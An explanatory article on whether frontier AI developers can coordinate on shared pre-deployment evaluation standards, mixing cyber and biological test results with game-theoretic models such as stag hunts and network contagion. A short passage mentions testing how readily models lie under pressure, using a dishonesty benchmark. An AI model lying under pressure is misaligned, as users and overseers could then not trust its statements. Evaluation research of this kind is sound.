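# Coordination among AI developers on shared pre-deployment evaluation standards

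## What a shared evaluation standard would be

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they usually run a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests what dangerous things the model can do, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards work. Developers do much of this testing in-house, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, and each decides largely for itself what to test, how much effort to put into the tests, and which results should change its plans.

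A shared evaluation standard would set one rule on these matters for all developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), offered to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. Developers hire one another's staff, form partnerships and share investors, and these ties may affect whether they agree on a standard and whether it is demanding or convenient.

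The companies in question are chiefly these:

- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models
- Anthropic, which makes Claude
- Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini
- xAI, which makes Grok and also trades as SpaceXAI
- Meta, Microsoft and Amazon
- DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, both Chinese

### One test, from question to release

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) traces how one of the model's test results fed into the release. The test checked whether the model could carry out a complete cyberattack without help. It used a cyber range, an isolated imitation of a corporate network, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. With a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), GPT-5.5 completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. No model from before 2026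 had finished it.

A score like that means little until someone compares it with a threshold. Under OpenAI's policy, models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets have "High" cyber capability, and OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in that class. OpenAI still released the model, but the classification led it to add safeguards, open an access programme for trusted users, and publish the results in a system card, the public report that accompanies a model. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a high score is the bad result, and it more often leads to extra protection than to a cancelled launch.

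Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview sixteen days earlier. When the AI Security Institute ran it on the same range, the model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so the stronger result triggered no rule, and any precautions the company took were at its own discretion.

### Types of evaluation

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of the large developers fund and belong to, tried to make the vocabulary more consistent. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts evaluations in two ways, one of which is by method. The methods are benchmarks (fixed sets of scored questions or tasks), red-teaming (people or programs attack the model to find its weak points) and controlled trials (some participants work with the model and others without it).

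The Forum distinguishes maximal capability evaluations from safeguard evaluations by their purpose. The first test the most a model can do before the developer adds guardrails. The second test what still gets past the guardrails once they are in place. Uplift studies, usually controlled trials, measure how much better people do at a risky task with the model than with, say, a search engine.

The Forum undertook this because current evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology". Four months later, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) divided the field differently. It describes relative assessments, in which developers compare a new model with an older one they already consider safe; bottleneck assessments, in which they check for a particular skill that experts think is holding attackers back; and threat simulations, in which they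 play through a large part of an attack. The two schemes are compatible, since an assessment in the later one is a set of evaluations plus the analysis of them. But the field is still some way from a common language if one organisation needs both schemes.

### What "tested for biological risk" can mean

xAI wrote about Grok 4.6, "Before we release a model, we test biological capability." Anthropic could truthfully write the same sentence about Claude, although the two companies' testing has differed.

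Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a controlled trial. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. A summary of Anthropic's *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) also lists expert red-teaming, virology questions and a test of whether the model could get around DNA-order screening. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background make such weapons, so it released the model under ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable trial at the other six companies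 it reviewed in July 2025, including xAI.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports benchmarks. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work, and 90.9% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. xAI calls this knowledge "sub-threshold" but gives no threshold in the card's biology section. An xAI draft policy (2025) had pencilled in 15% as an example threshold for the virology test, next to an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. That figure was a placeholder, and xAI may have meant it for the model with its safeguards on, so it would be unfair to hold Grok 4.5 to it. The criterion that xAI did adopt, in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is of another kind: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry.

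Anthropic's trial was an uplift study on a model without guardrails, so it could not show whether the safeguards on the released model would hold. xAI's 1-in-20 release criterion is a safeguard evaluation, which a model can meet by refusing, whether it has an expert virologist's knowledge or none. A careful evaluator would want both kinds of evidence. Both developers can truthfully say they "tested" a model, but an outsider can't tell from that word which kind of evidence a developer has.

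Refusal rates also depend on how testers ask. According to Kumari, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single prompts may miss a model that refuses at first but complies after several follow-up questions. xAI runs multi-turn attacks, and it reports that under attack Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of the prompts it should have refused. But xAI's stated release criterion does not include that figure.

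### What a standard has to fix

A shared evaluation standard would start with which risks to cover. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all track cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, but a developer can track a risk without having a threshold for it, as the Mythos Preview case showed. xAI groups its risks into malicious use and loss of control, and its tests for loss of control include how readily a model lies under pressure.

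A shared standard would also cover the method, including how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, which the field calls elicitation. Competent testers can get different results from the same model. On the cyber range, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that never completes the attack on one budget may complete it on a larger one. Safety training can also hide abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum considers it good practice to keep a version of the model that seldom refuses, for testing only. Without one, a score can fail to measure ability. In xAI's comparison on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.0% because it refused every task. GPT-5.5 scores 73.7% in that comparison and 81.8% in OpenAI's own set-up,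 which used a subset of the benchmark.

Developers also differ over thresholds, and some have hardly any. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks one company down for naming its biology benchmarks without stating what score would cause concern. A threshold can also be precise but lenient. xAI's stated criterion for honesty is a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

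Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that shows how much detail a rule needs. A developer would add safeguards once its model completed the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, on a budget of 100 million tokens, with the same test software for everyone and a number of attempts announced in advance. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have met that condition. The number of attempts matters because ten attempts give only a rough estimate, and 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The proposal requires the lower end of that range, computed with the standard Clopper–Pearson formula, to exceed zero, so that a single lucky run doesn't decide the matter. But one success is enough to put the lower end above zero (about 0.25% for 1 in 10 at the usual 95% confidence level), so one lucky run would still trigger the rule.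 Requiring a lower end above some small positive number would fix this, but developers would have to agree on the number.

Who runs the tests is a separate question from which tests are run. Most developers keep their assessment team apart from the team that builds the model, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but both work for the same company. An outside body can repeat a cyber-range test fairly easily if the developer gives it the model. Checking a claim such as "only vetted customers can use this" is much harder, because the outside body would need the developer's records on how often its identity checks and monitoring fail.

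Evaluations take time, whether outsiders or the developer's own staff run them. The Forum estimates a few days for a relative assessment and a few days to a couple of weeks for a bottleneck assessment of a model close to a threshold, or longer if early findings look bad. It considers threat simulations too expensive to repeat for every model. Anthropic has nonetheless kept using people as well as automated tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the biological and chemical testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, lists Anthropic's dependence on human-intensive evaluations as its first observation.

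A standard would also have to specify what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The response can follow directly from how the model is classified. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons but not with novel ones, and therefore applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. Other possible consequences are a delay, a restricted release, or a halt to training.

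Publication is the last step, and outsiders need it to check the earlier ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for what a developer should report about its chemical and biological evaluations, because existing reports often left outsiders unable to judge how good the testing was. STREAM is a candidate for a shared standard for reporting, but not for the tests themselves, since a developer could meet all 28 criteria by describing a weak test in detail.

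### Three places the developers could end up

One possible outcome is a common rigorous standard, in which every developer runs the same demanding tests, or tests that outsiders can show to be equivalent, and accepts the same consequences. Another is a common lax standard, such as public question sets and a refusal rate, which cost little and which most models can pass. A third is a patchwork, in which some developers are strict and others are not, or each is strict about something different. Anterola and colleagues describe the present landscape of thresholds as fragmented, and the examples above support that description.

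A patchwork of different evaluations can be defended on the grounds that the science is young and that a single test would give every developer the same blind spot. The Frontier Model Forum holds that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety may be as good as another. Anterola and colleagues respond by asking only for a minimum standard, measured in a shared way, that developers are free to exceed. That seems right as far as it goes, but under competitive pressure developers might do no more than the minimum, and a low minimum would then leave them all with lax evaluations.

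### Why this may be a coordination problem

Testing can delay a release, and how much the delay hurts a developer depends on what the others do. A two-week assessment would have used up most of the sixteen days between the releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer that is the only one to spend two weeks testing may lose customers to a rival's newer model, but no developer falls behind if they all do it. Safeguards can also put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals don't have them, because customers notice them. xAI advertises in the Grok 4.5 card that it does not restrict any legitimate use of the model, which is presumably a selling point only because some competitors do restrict such uses.

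The benefit of one developer being strict also depends on what the others do. If one company's model withholds help with biological weapons and another's provides it, the public is hardly safer. Anterola and colleagues collect passages in which developers acknowledge this. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind writes that its framework will reduce risk for society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

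These facts suggest that a developer might willingly be strict if it expected enough of the others to be strict, and lax if it expected them to be lax. In that case, either general strictness or general laxity could be what game theorists call an equilibrium, an outcome that lasts because no company would gain by departing from it alone. Which one developers reached would depend largely on what each company expected the others to do, so a credible announcement or a trusted intermediary could determine the outcome.

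A company might also gain by skipping the two weeks of evaluation even when all its rivals complete them. It would have the market to itself for that time, which for some companies may outweigh any loss of trust or added risk of an accident. In that case, a company would be more tempted to skip the evaluation if it were confident that the others would comply, and the strict standard would need somebody to enforce it. Nobody has the power to enforce a shared threshold today. California's law on frontier AI, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own published framework, not for falling short of a common one.

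## Equilibrium selection in theory

The simplest model of this problem has two developers. Each can be strict and follow a common rigorous standard, or be lax and run a cheaper test of its own. Game theorists call this game a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. A stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who waits for it while the others chase hares gets nothing.

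### Two developers and two choices

The table gives the payoff to the developer choosing the row. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any company's accounts.

| | The other is strict | The other is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 18 | 0 |
| **Lax** | 14 | 12 |

If both developers are strict, each gets 18, the highest payoff, because neither loses customers to the other and both benefit from a more trusted industry. If only one is strict, it loses customers to its lax rival and gets 0, while the rival gets 14. If both are lax, each gets 12.

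Both being strict is an equilibrium, because a developer that switched to lax alone would drop from 18 to 14. Both being lax is also an equilibrium, because a developer that switched to strict alone would drop from 12 to 0. If the payoff for being lax while the other is strict were above 18 instead of 14, each developer would do better by being lax whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Whether real developers are in this game or a prisoner's dilemma is an empirical question.

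In the stag hunt, what a developer should do depends on how likely it thinks the other is to be strict. Call that probability q. Being strict earns 18q on average, and being lax earns 14q + 12(1 − q). Strict is better once q exceeds

q* = (12 − 0) / ((18 − 14) + (12 − 0)) = 12/16 = 0.75.

This is the adoption threshold. A developer loses 12 by being strict when its rival is lax, and 4 by being lax when its rival is strict. In a larger group, the threshold is the share of relevant other developers that must be strict before a developer does better by being strict too. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) shows this for players who each interact with their neighbours.

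The strict equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives both developers more than the lax equilibrium does, but the lax equilibrium is risk-dominant. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the two players' deviation losses, which are what each would lose by switching while the other does not. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is 4 × 4 = 16 for strict and 12 × 12 = 144 for lax. An equivalent test is to compare the average payoffs of a developer that treats its rival's two choices as equally likely, which are 9 for strict and 13 for lax.

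Now suppose a lax developer pays a penalty of 5 whatever its rival does. The penalty might be a fine or lost contracts with customers who want proof of testing.

| | The other is strict | The other is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 18 | 0 |
| **Lax, with penalty** | 9 | 7 |

The threshold falls to q* = (7 − 0) / ((18 − 9) + (7 − 0)) = 7/16 = 0.4375. The products of deviation losses are now 81 for strict and 49 for lax, so strict is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. It becomes risk-dominant once the penalty passes 4. But both being lax is still an equilibrium, because a developer that became strict alone would fall from 7 to 0. Removing that equilibrium would take a penalty above 12. A modest penalty makes strictness a reasonable choice for a developer that is unsure of its rival, but two developers that firmly expect each other to be lax will stay lax.

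### Why the better equilibrium isn't automatic

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published the first general theory of equilibrium selection. They had invented risk dominance, but they ranked payoff dominance above it, so in their theory rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everybody. Two rational developers facing the first table would therefore both be strict. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) reports that Harsanyi and Selten knew that ranking payoff dominance first was hard to justify.

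*Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014) explains why the standard assumptions of game theory don't give players a reason to coordinate, even on an option that is better for everyone. A developer has a reason to be strict only if it expects its rival to be strict, and the rival is in the same position, so each can reason about the other's reasoning without end. The same problem arises when the answer looks trivial, as when two software companies choose between standards, one of which is twice as good for both, and get nothing unless they match. Over 96% of people in one experiment coordinated in that game, but the standard assumptions alone can't explain how.

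In the software game, the better standard is also the safer choice, so players can easily choose it by common sense. In a stag hunt, the better outcome requires the riskier choice. Van Damme and Carlsson ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if a certain other person accepts a similar one, but loses you $90,000 if that person declines. Both players accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but you would need to be 90% sure that the other person will accept to break even on average. They suspect that many people would hesitate even if the two could talk first.

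Harsanyi eventually dropped payoff dominance from his theory after reconsidering the stag hunt. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) proposes estimating how likely each equilibrium is from the strength of each player's incentives. In the first table, a developer that expects laxness has 12 at stake in matching it, while one that expects strictness has only 4 at stake, so the lax equilibrium has the advantage on that kind of measure.

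Some researchers still defend payoff dominance, or at least try to explain why players so often choose the better outcome. One explanation is team reasoning, in which players ask what would be best for them jointly. Two strict developers earn 36 between them and two lax ones earn 24, so developers reasoning as a team would choose strict. But this replaces the players' own payoffs with the group's, which is a strong assumption to make about competing companies. Pulford and colleagues prefer the idea that people choose as though the other player will see their move and then make the best response to it. A developer reasoning this way expects its rival to match its choice, so it compares 18 for strict with 12 for lax and chooses strict.

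AI developers don't have to move at the same time, so for them this could be more than a mental trick. A developer could openly adopt the rigorous standard and wait for its rivals to respond, but they would have to be able to see that it had done so.

### Slight uncertainty about the payoffs

The tables assume that both developers know every payoff exactly, and that each knows the other knows. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found that relaxing this assumption slightly can determine which equilibrium the players reach. In what they call a global game, the actual payoffs are drawn at random from a range, and each player gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of them.

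Suppose developers are unsure of the penalty for laxness. Some estimates may even be negative, if laxness could be more profitable than the first table implies. If the penalty is below −4, a developer does better by being lax, even when its rival is certain to be strict. If the penalty is above 12, it does better by being strict, even when its rival is certain to be lax. Between those values, the better choice depends on what the rival does.

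A developer whose estimate is −3.9 would do slightly better by being strict if it could be sure its rival would be strict too, earning 18 instead of 17.9. But its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, and a rival with an estimate below −4 will certainly be lax. Gaining 0.1 isn't worth the risk of earning 0, so this developer is lax as well. Its rival can work that out, so a developer with an estimate of −3.8 faces the same problem, and the argument continues up the scale in small steps. A matching argument starts at 12 and moves down. The two meet at 4, where a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be strict or lax earns 9 on average from either choice.

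So developers are lax when they estimate the penalty at less than 4 and strict when they estimate it at more than 4, which is the risk-dominant choice. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proved this for two-player games with two choices each, as the errors shrink to zero. The errors can be tiny because the argument depends on developers being uncertain what the others believe about each other's beliefs.

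That is a strong result, but it holds only if private information is much more precise than the players' shared information. Lecture slides on global games from MIT OpenCourseWare show that if both become more precise together, the switching point can land anywhere, depending on what the shared information indicates. This seems relevant to AI companies, which read the same system cards and the same news. Clear public evidence that lax developers will soon face serious consequences could make developers strict below the point that risk dominance would suggest, and evidence that nobody will be punished could have the opposite effect.

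### Rare mistakes

Another approach does not assume sophisticated reasoning and looks at what happens over a long time. In a simple example, a hundred developers meet in random pairs. The choice that currently earns more spreads through the population, but occasionally a developer picks the other one by mistake or as an experiment.

With the payoffs in the first table, an all-strict population starts moving towards laxness once about 25 developers turn lax by mistake at the same time, while an all-lax population needs about 76 to turn strict. If mistakes are independent and rare, 76 at once are far less likely than 25, so in the long run the population is lax almost all the time. With the penalty of 5, it takes about 56 simultaneous mistakes to leave strictness and 45 to leave laxness, so the population is strict most of the time.

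Theorists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if it keeps appearing in the long run as the mistake rate approaches zero. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) showed that in symmetric two-by-two games like this one, repeated mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. H. Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in a similar model that year. Risk dominance therefore has support both from models that assume players reason very deeply and from models that assume they hardly reason at all.

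If each of a hundred developers errs 1% of the time, 25 simultaneous mistakes will not happen in the lifetime of any industry, so in practice the industry would stay wherever it began. A small group can shift much sooner. Among eight developers following the same rule, two lapses are enough to start the slide from strictness, while seven developers would have to become strict at once to leave laxness. If each departs from its usual choice 10% of the time, at least two do so in about one period in five, but seven or more do so less than once in a million periods. In a group of eight, a penalty of 6 would reverse this asymmetry, but the penalty of 5 would not quite do so, because leaving laxness would still take five departures and leaving strictness only four.

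Dall'Asta reports a more basic objection. If the chance of a mistake can depend in any way on the players' current state, a theorist can make any outcome stable by choosing suitable mistake rates. For AI developers, equal rates look doubtful. A company with a rigorous programme can easily skip a test when a deadline is close, but a company without one is unlikely to run a two-week threat simulation by accident. This would make laxness even more durable than the model with equal rates implies. On the other hand, a scare might lead one company, or several together, to turn strict deliberately, which independent mistakes cannot represent.

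### When the most careless developer decides the outcome

In larger groups, the outcome depends heavily on how many developers must be strict before strictness is worth anything. The weakest-link game is one extreme, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. In the usual version, players gain a fixed amount for each unit of the group's lowest effort and lose a smaller amount for each unit of their own. Effort above the minimum is wasted, and any level of effort is an equilibrium if everybody chooses it.

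The game fits evaluation when one careless release can harm everyone, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. The other developers may suffer too, since lawmakers may well treat the whole industry alike after a disaster. The game fits less well for harms that build up with each release, such as fraud, because each strict developer then prevents some of the harm whatever the others do. It also leaves out private benefits of testing, such as fewer lawsuits. If only the most capable models pose a danger, developers well behind the frontier do not yet contribute to it, so the group that has to coordinate may be smaller than the industry.

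Van Damme and Carlsson analyse a family of stag hunts that includes a case with this structure. Strictness pays a prize if all players choose it and nothing otherwise, while laxness pays a fixed amount. With two players, every selection method they compare gives the same answer, which is that players are strict if laxness is worth less than half the prize. With more than two, the methods come apart. For ten developers, their formulas give these cutoffs:

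| Selection method | What a player assumes about the others | Strict if laxness is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| Product of deviation losses | They all do the same thing, with even odds on which | 50% of the prize |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance, extended to groups | Each decides separately, and is less likely to be strict the more laxness is worth | About 18% |
| Slight uncertainty about payoffs | Any number of strict players, from none to all nine, is equally likely | 10% |
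| Resistance dominance, a variant by Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen | Each tosses a separate coin | About 0.2% |

If the prize is 18 and ten developers are slightly uncertain about payoffs, they would be strict only if laxness were worth less than 1.8. Under the coin-toss assumption, laxness would have to be worth less than about 0.04.

The methods disagree because they make different assumptions about how correlated the other players' choices are. If developers expect the rest of the industry to act together, the size of the group hardly matters, but if they expect each company to decide independently, every additional developer makes strictness a riskier choice. The formulas don't show which belief AI companies hold, and their cutoffs are too far apart to treat any one of them as the theory's prediction.

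The kind of uncertainty matters too. The result for global games depends on developers being unsure about something that affects them all, such as how harshly the market will punish laxness. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider private temptations, where each player has a small, independent chance that laxness pays far more than usual. The strict equilibrium can then survive if the chance that nobody else is tempted is at least the ratio of laxness's usual value to the prize. If that ratio is two-thirds, two developers could each face temptation up to a third of the time, but ten could each face it only about 4.4% of the time. A funding crisis at one company resembles a private temptation, while doubt about future regulation resembles the shared uncertainty in global games. Real developers presumably face both.

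### Waiting for someone else to go first

Developers could, in principle, solve this problem by moving in sequence. If one developer chooses strict evaluations first and its rival can see that choice, the rival's best response is to be strict too. The first developer knows this, so it chooses strict evaluations. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this possibility in 1985, in a model of firms deciding whether to leave an old technical standard for a new one. When firms had the same preferences and knew it, they never got stuck with an old standard that all of them wanted to leave.

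In Farrell and Saloner's model, firms can get stuck on an old standard when each is unsure how much the others want to switch. A very keen firm switches at once and hopes the others follow. A moderately keen firm will join a switch that has begun but won't risk starting one. If every firm is moderately keen, none of them switches, although all would be better off on the new standard, an outcome Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia.

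In the first table, a developer that goes first earns 18 if its rival follows and 0 if it doesn't, and it can get 12 by staying as it is. It should go first only if it is more than two-thirds sure of being followed. Two developers that are each 60% sure will both hold back, even if both would have followed. Waiting is even more attractive if the rival might take the risk instead. In Farrell and Saloner's model, letting firms talk removed the inertia when both wanted the change. When only one firm wanted it, talking could increase the inertia, because the reluctant firm could use the conversation to discourage its rival.

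Some internet standards have stalled for reasons like these. In *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, Avramopoulos (2016) discusses internet routing, the system networks use to tell one another where to send data, which is vulnerable to accidents and attacks. A network that adopts a secure version alone pays for it and gains no security, but the benefits grow quickly as others join. He makes a similar case about IPv6, the newer addressing system, which was still spreading slowly years after the old one ran out of addresses. About 50,000 independently run networks had to decide whether to adopt these standards. A dozen or so AI developers could all meet in one room, so they should find it easier to learn what the others want. Their interests may differ more, though, since a network that adopts secure routing does not usually lose customers to a competitor by doing so.

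### How to change the selection

The most direct way to change the outcome is to change the payoffs. In the first table, a penalty on laxness of just over 4 is enough to make strict risk-dominant. A reward for joint strictness would have to add more than 8 to the 18 to have the same effect, and a payment to developers that turn out to be strict alone would also have to exceed 8. The penalty can be half as large because it increases what a developer loses by switching from strict to lax and also reduces what it loses by switching from lax to strict.

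Compensation for being strict alone has a different advantage in that nobody may ever need to pay it. Avramopoulos proposes an insurer that covers early adopters of a new technology for slightly more than their costs. If a guarantee raised the payoff from being strict alone to just above 12, strict would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Both developers would then be strict, and neither would have a claim. He finds that everybody could end up cooperating without anyone having bought a policy. An AI version would need an insurer that could cover a frontier developer's lost sales and tell whether a claimant had followed the standard. A private insurer seems unlikely to take that on, though a government or a joint industry fund might.

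Players can also reduce one another's risk. Wang and colleagues simulated learning programs in a stag hunt where hunting together earned 2 each, foraging earned 1, and hunting alone lost between 2 and 10. When the programs could give part of their rewards to each other during training, more of them learned to hunt together. The gifts helped early, while hunting was still risky. A gift always lowers the giver's reward in that round, so the programs stopped giving once they had settled on a choice. Similarly, a developer could give its rivals free test software, which would make strict evaluation cheaper for them. A selfish company would do this only if it expected a later return.

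A conditional pledge needs less money. In the simplest form that Avramopoulos describes, each player may vote for adoption, and the votes bind only if everyone votes. Any player that then fails to adopt pays a penalty at least as large as the cost of adopting. Voting is safe because a developer that votes can still stay lax if any other developer doesn't vote. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter similarly collect pledges only if a project reaches its target. A later paper, *On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018), stresses that the mere possibility of committing can bring about the better outcome.

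The pledge does not guarantee success. If nobody expects the others to sign, nobody has a positive reason to sign either, although signing would not make them worse off. The pledge also depends on a body that can enforce commitments and check afterwards who kept them, and AI developers have no such body today.

The enforcement a pledge needs depends partly on how many signatures bring it into force. Unanimity is fragile in a big group, and Avramopoulos suggests that a large enough subset would do, because the remaining players would then want to adopt anyway. Suppose there are eight developers with the 75% threshold from the first table. If the pledge binds at seven signatures, each signatory can count on at least six of the seven others (86%) being strict. Being strict is then each signatory's best choice, and the eighth developer has reason to join. If the pledge binds at four, each signatory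 can count on only three of the seven others (43%) and would prefer to withdraw, so the pledge would hold only under threat of penalties. With the penalty of 5 on laxness, five signatures would be enough. In a weakest-link game all eight have to sign, so any one developer can block the pledge by refusing.

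## What ties change in theory

In the models so far, every developer is equally exposed to every other. But a company's results may depend on only some of its rivals, such as those that sell to the same customers. Theorists call this local interaction. Each player makes one choice, plays it against everyone it has a tie to, and earns the average of the results. The pattern of ties can then determine whether a standard spreads, even when the payoffs stay the same.

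### Six developers

The payoffs with the penalty of 5 on laxness give an adoption threshold of 0.4375. In a ring of six developers, each has ties to the two beside it. If one of a developer's neighbours is strict and the other is lax, the strict share of its neighbours is 0.5, which is above the threshold. The developer then earns 9 on average by being strict (half of 18 plus half of 0) and 8 by being lax (half of 9 plus half of 7).

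Suppose all six are lax until two adjacent developers turn strict. Each has the other as a strict neighbour, so both stay strict. The developers on either side of the pair now have one strict neighbour too, so they turn strict, and the last two do the same in the following round.

Now give every developer a tie to all five others, with the same payoffs.

| Strict at the start | Strict share among a strict developer's ties | Strict share among a lax developer's ties | Result |
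|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | All become lax |
| 3 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | Depends on who moves first |
| 4 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | All become strict |

The two strict developers who converted the whole ring now become lax themselves, and nobody joins them. With three strict developers, the strict ones want to become lax and the lax ones want to become strict, so the outcome depends on who moves first. If a lax developer does, there are four strict developers and the rest follow, but if a strict developer does, the remaining two become lax as well.

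Without the penalty, the threshold is 0.75 and the pair fails on the ring too, because a developer with one strict neighbour earns 9 by being strict and 13 by being lax. The ring now helps laxness spread. If two adjacent developers lapse in a ring that was wholly strict, their neighbours follow, and two rounds later all six are lax. In the fully connected group, a single lapse does no harm at this threshold, and after two lapses the outcome depends on the order of moves. Sparse ties therefore make it easier for a small cluster to spread whichever choice is risk-dominant, strict or lax.

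### How fast and how far a choice spreads

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied large populations in which players interact with their neighbours and occasionally experiment. The risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in the long run, as it does when players meet at random, but it does so much sooner. Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in a large population that mixes uniformly, whereas risk dominance may affect play soon enough to matter when neighbourhoods are small.

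When the hundred developers of the previous section met in random pairs, they needed about 45 simultaneous mistakes to leave laxness under the penalty of 5. On a ring, two adjacent mistakes are enough, even among a thousand developers. One may be enough if a neighbour responds before the developer who made the mistake switches back. Developers' starting choices can also make mistakes unnecessary. According to *Interactive contagion*, a large enough population with nearest-neighbour ties ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium from a random start, provided each player has some chance of starting with that choice.

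The gain in speed is smaller in a small industry. If each of six developers errs 1% of the time, two neighbours on a ring err together about once in 1,700 periods. In the fully connected group, at least three must err together, which happens about once in 51,000 periods, and three may not be enough. Both are very long waits if a period is a product cycle. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, a survey (Weidenholzer, 2010), also gives a minimum group size for the long-run result. The proof requires more than (k + 1)² players, where k is the number of neighbours each player has on either side. Six developers are enough if each has two neighbours, but at least ten are needed if each has four.

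Rings are a special case. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asked which networks in general let a choice spread from a finite group to an infinite population. He found that none do if the adoption threshold is above one half, because each new adopter must then have more ties to adopters than to holdouts, and so every adoption reduces the number of ties between the two groups. A finite group starts with finitely many such ties, so the spread eventually stops.

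Many networks have a much lower limit than one half. On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, a choice spreads only if its threshold is at most 1/4. Adding the four diagonal neighbours raises the limit to 3/8. In a hierarchy where everyone has one superior and three subordinates, the limit is also 1/4. Morris shows that the limit approaches one half when the pattern of ties is fairly uniform and neighbours' neighbours tend to be neighbours themselves, so that the number of players within reach grows slowly with each step.

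A choice stops spreading when it meets a cohesive group, one whose members have most of their ties to each other. Suppose the six developers form two camps of three, one strict and one lax. Each developer has ties to the two others in its own camp and to one in the other camp. Only a third of a lax developer's ties are to strict developers, which is below the threshold of 0.4375, so it stays lax. For a strict developer the share is two-thirds, so it stays strict and the industry remains split. A penalty above about 6.7 would bring the threshold below one third, and the lax camp would become strict. With no penalty, the strict camp would become lax, because two-thirds is below the threshold of 0.75.

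Tomassini and Pestelacci (2018) report in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* that if everyone has a tie to everyone and the payoffs are the same for all, the only stable outcomes are uniform ones. A patchwork of standards therefore suggests that some developers matter little to some others, that their payoffs differ, or that the industry has not settled yet, which may take very long. Dall'Asta finds that full coordination can be the stochastically stable outcome on random networks, while players who simply make their best response get trapped at low or middling levels of coordination because the number of such traps grows exponentially with the number of players.

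### Which networks help

Proofs cover networks with simple structures, so in *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games*, Buskens and Snijders (2015) simulated play on 112,614 different networks of 2 to 25 players. In the version they report, each player begins with a 50% chance of either choice, and every round shifts that chance by ten percentage points towards the choice that would have given the highest payoff against its neighbours.

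The payoffs mattered more than the shape of the network. On average, 27% of players ended up making the payoff-dominant choice when the threshold was just above one half, 13% when it was just below 0.6, and 0.2% when it was above two-thirds. The network's shape made a noticeable difference only for thresholds between about 0.33 and 0.67. At 0.75, the threshold without a penalty, rearranging the ties would therefore have almost no effect. At 0.4375, strictness has the advantage, and the results imply that about 81% of players would end up strict. This estimate uses the results for thresholds near 0.56 with the two choices swapped, because the model is symmetric around one half.

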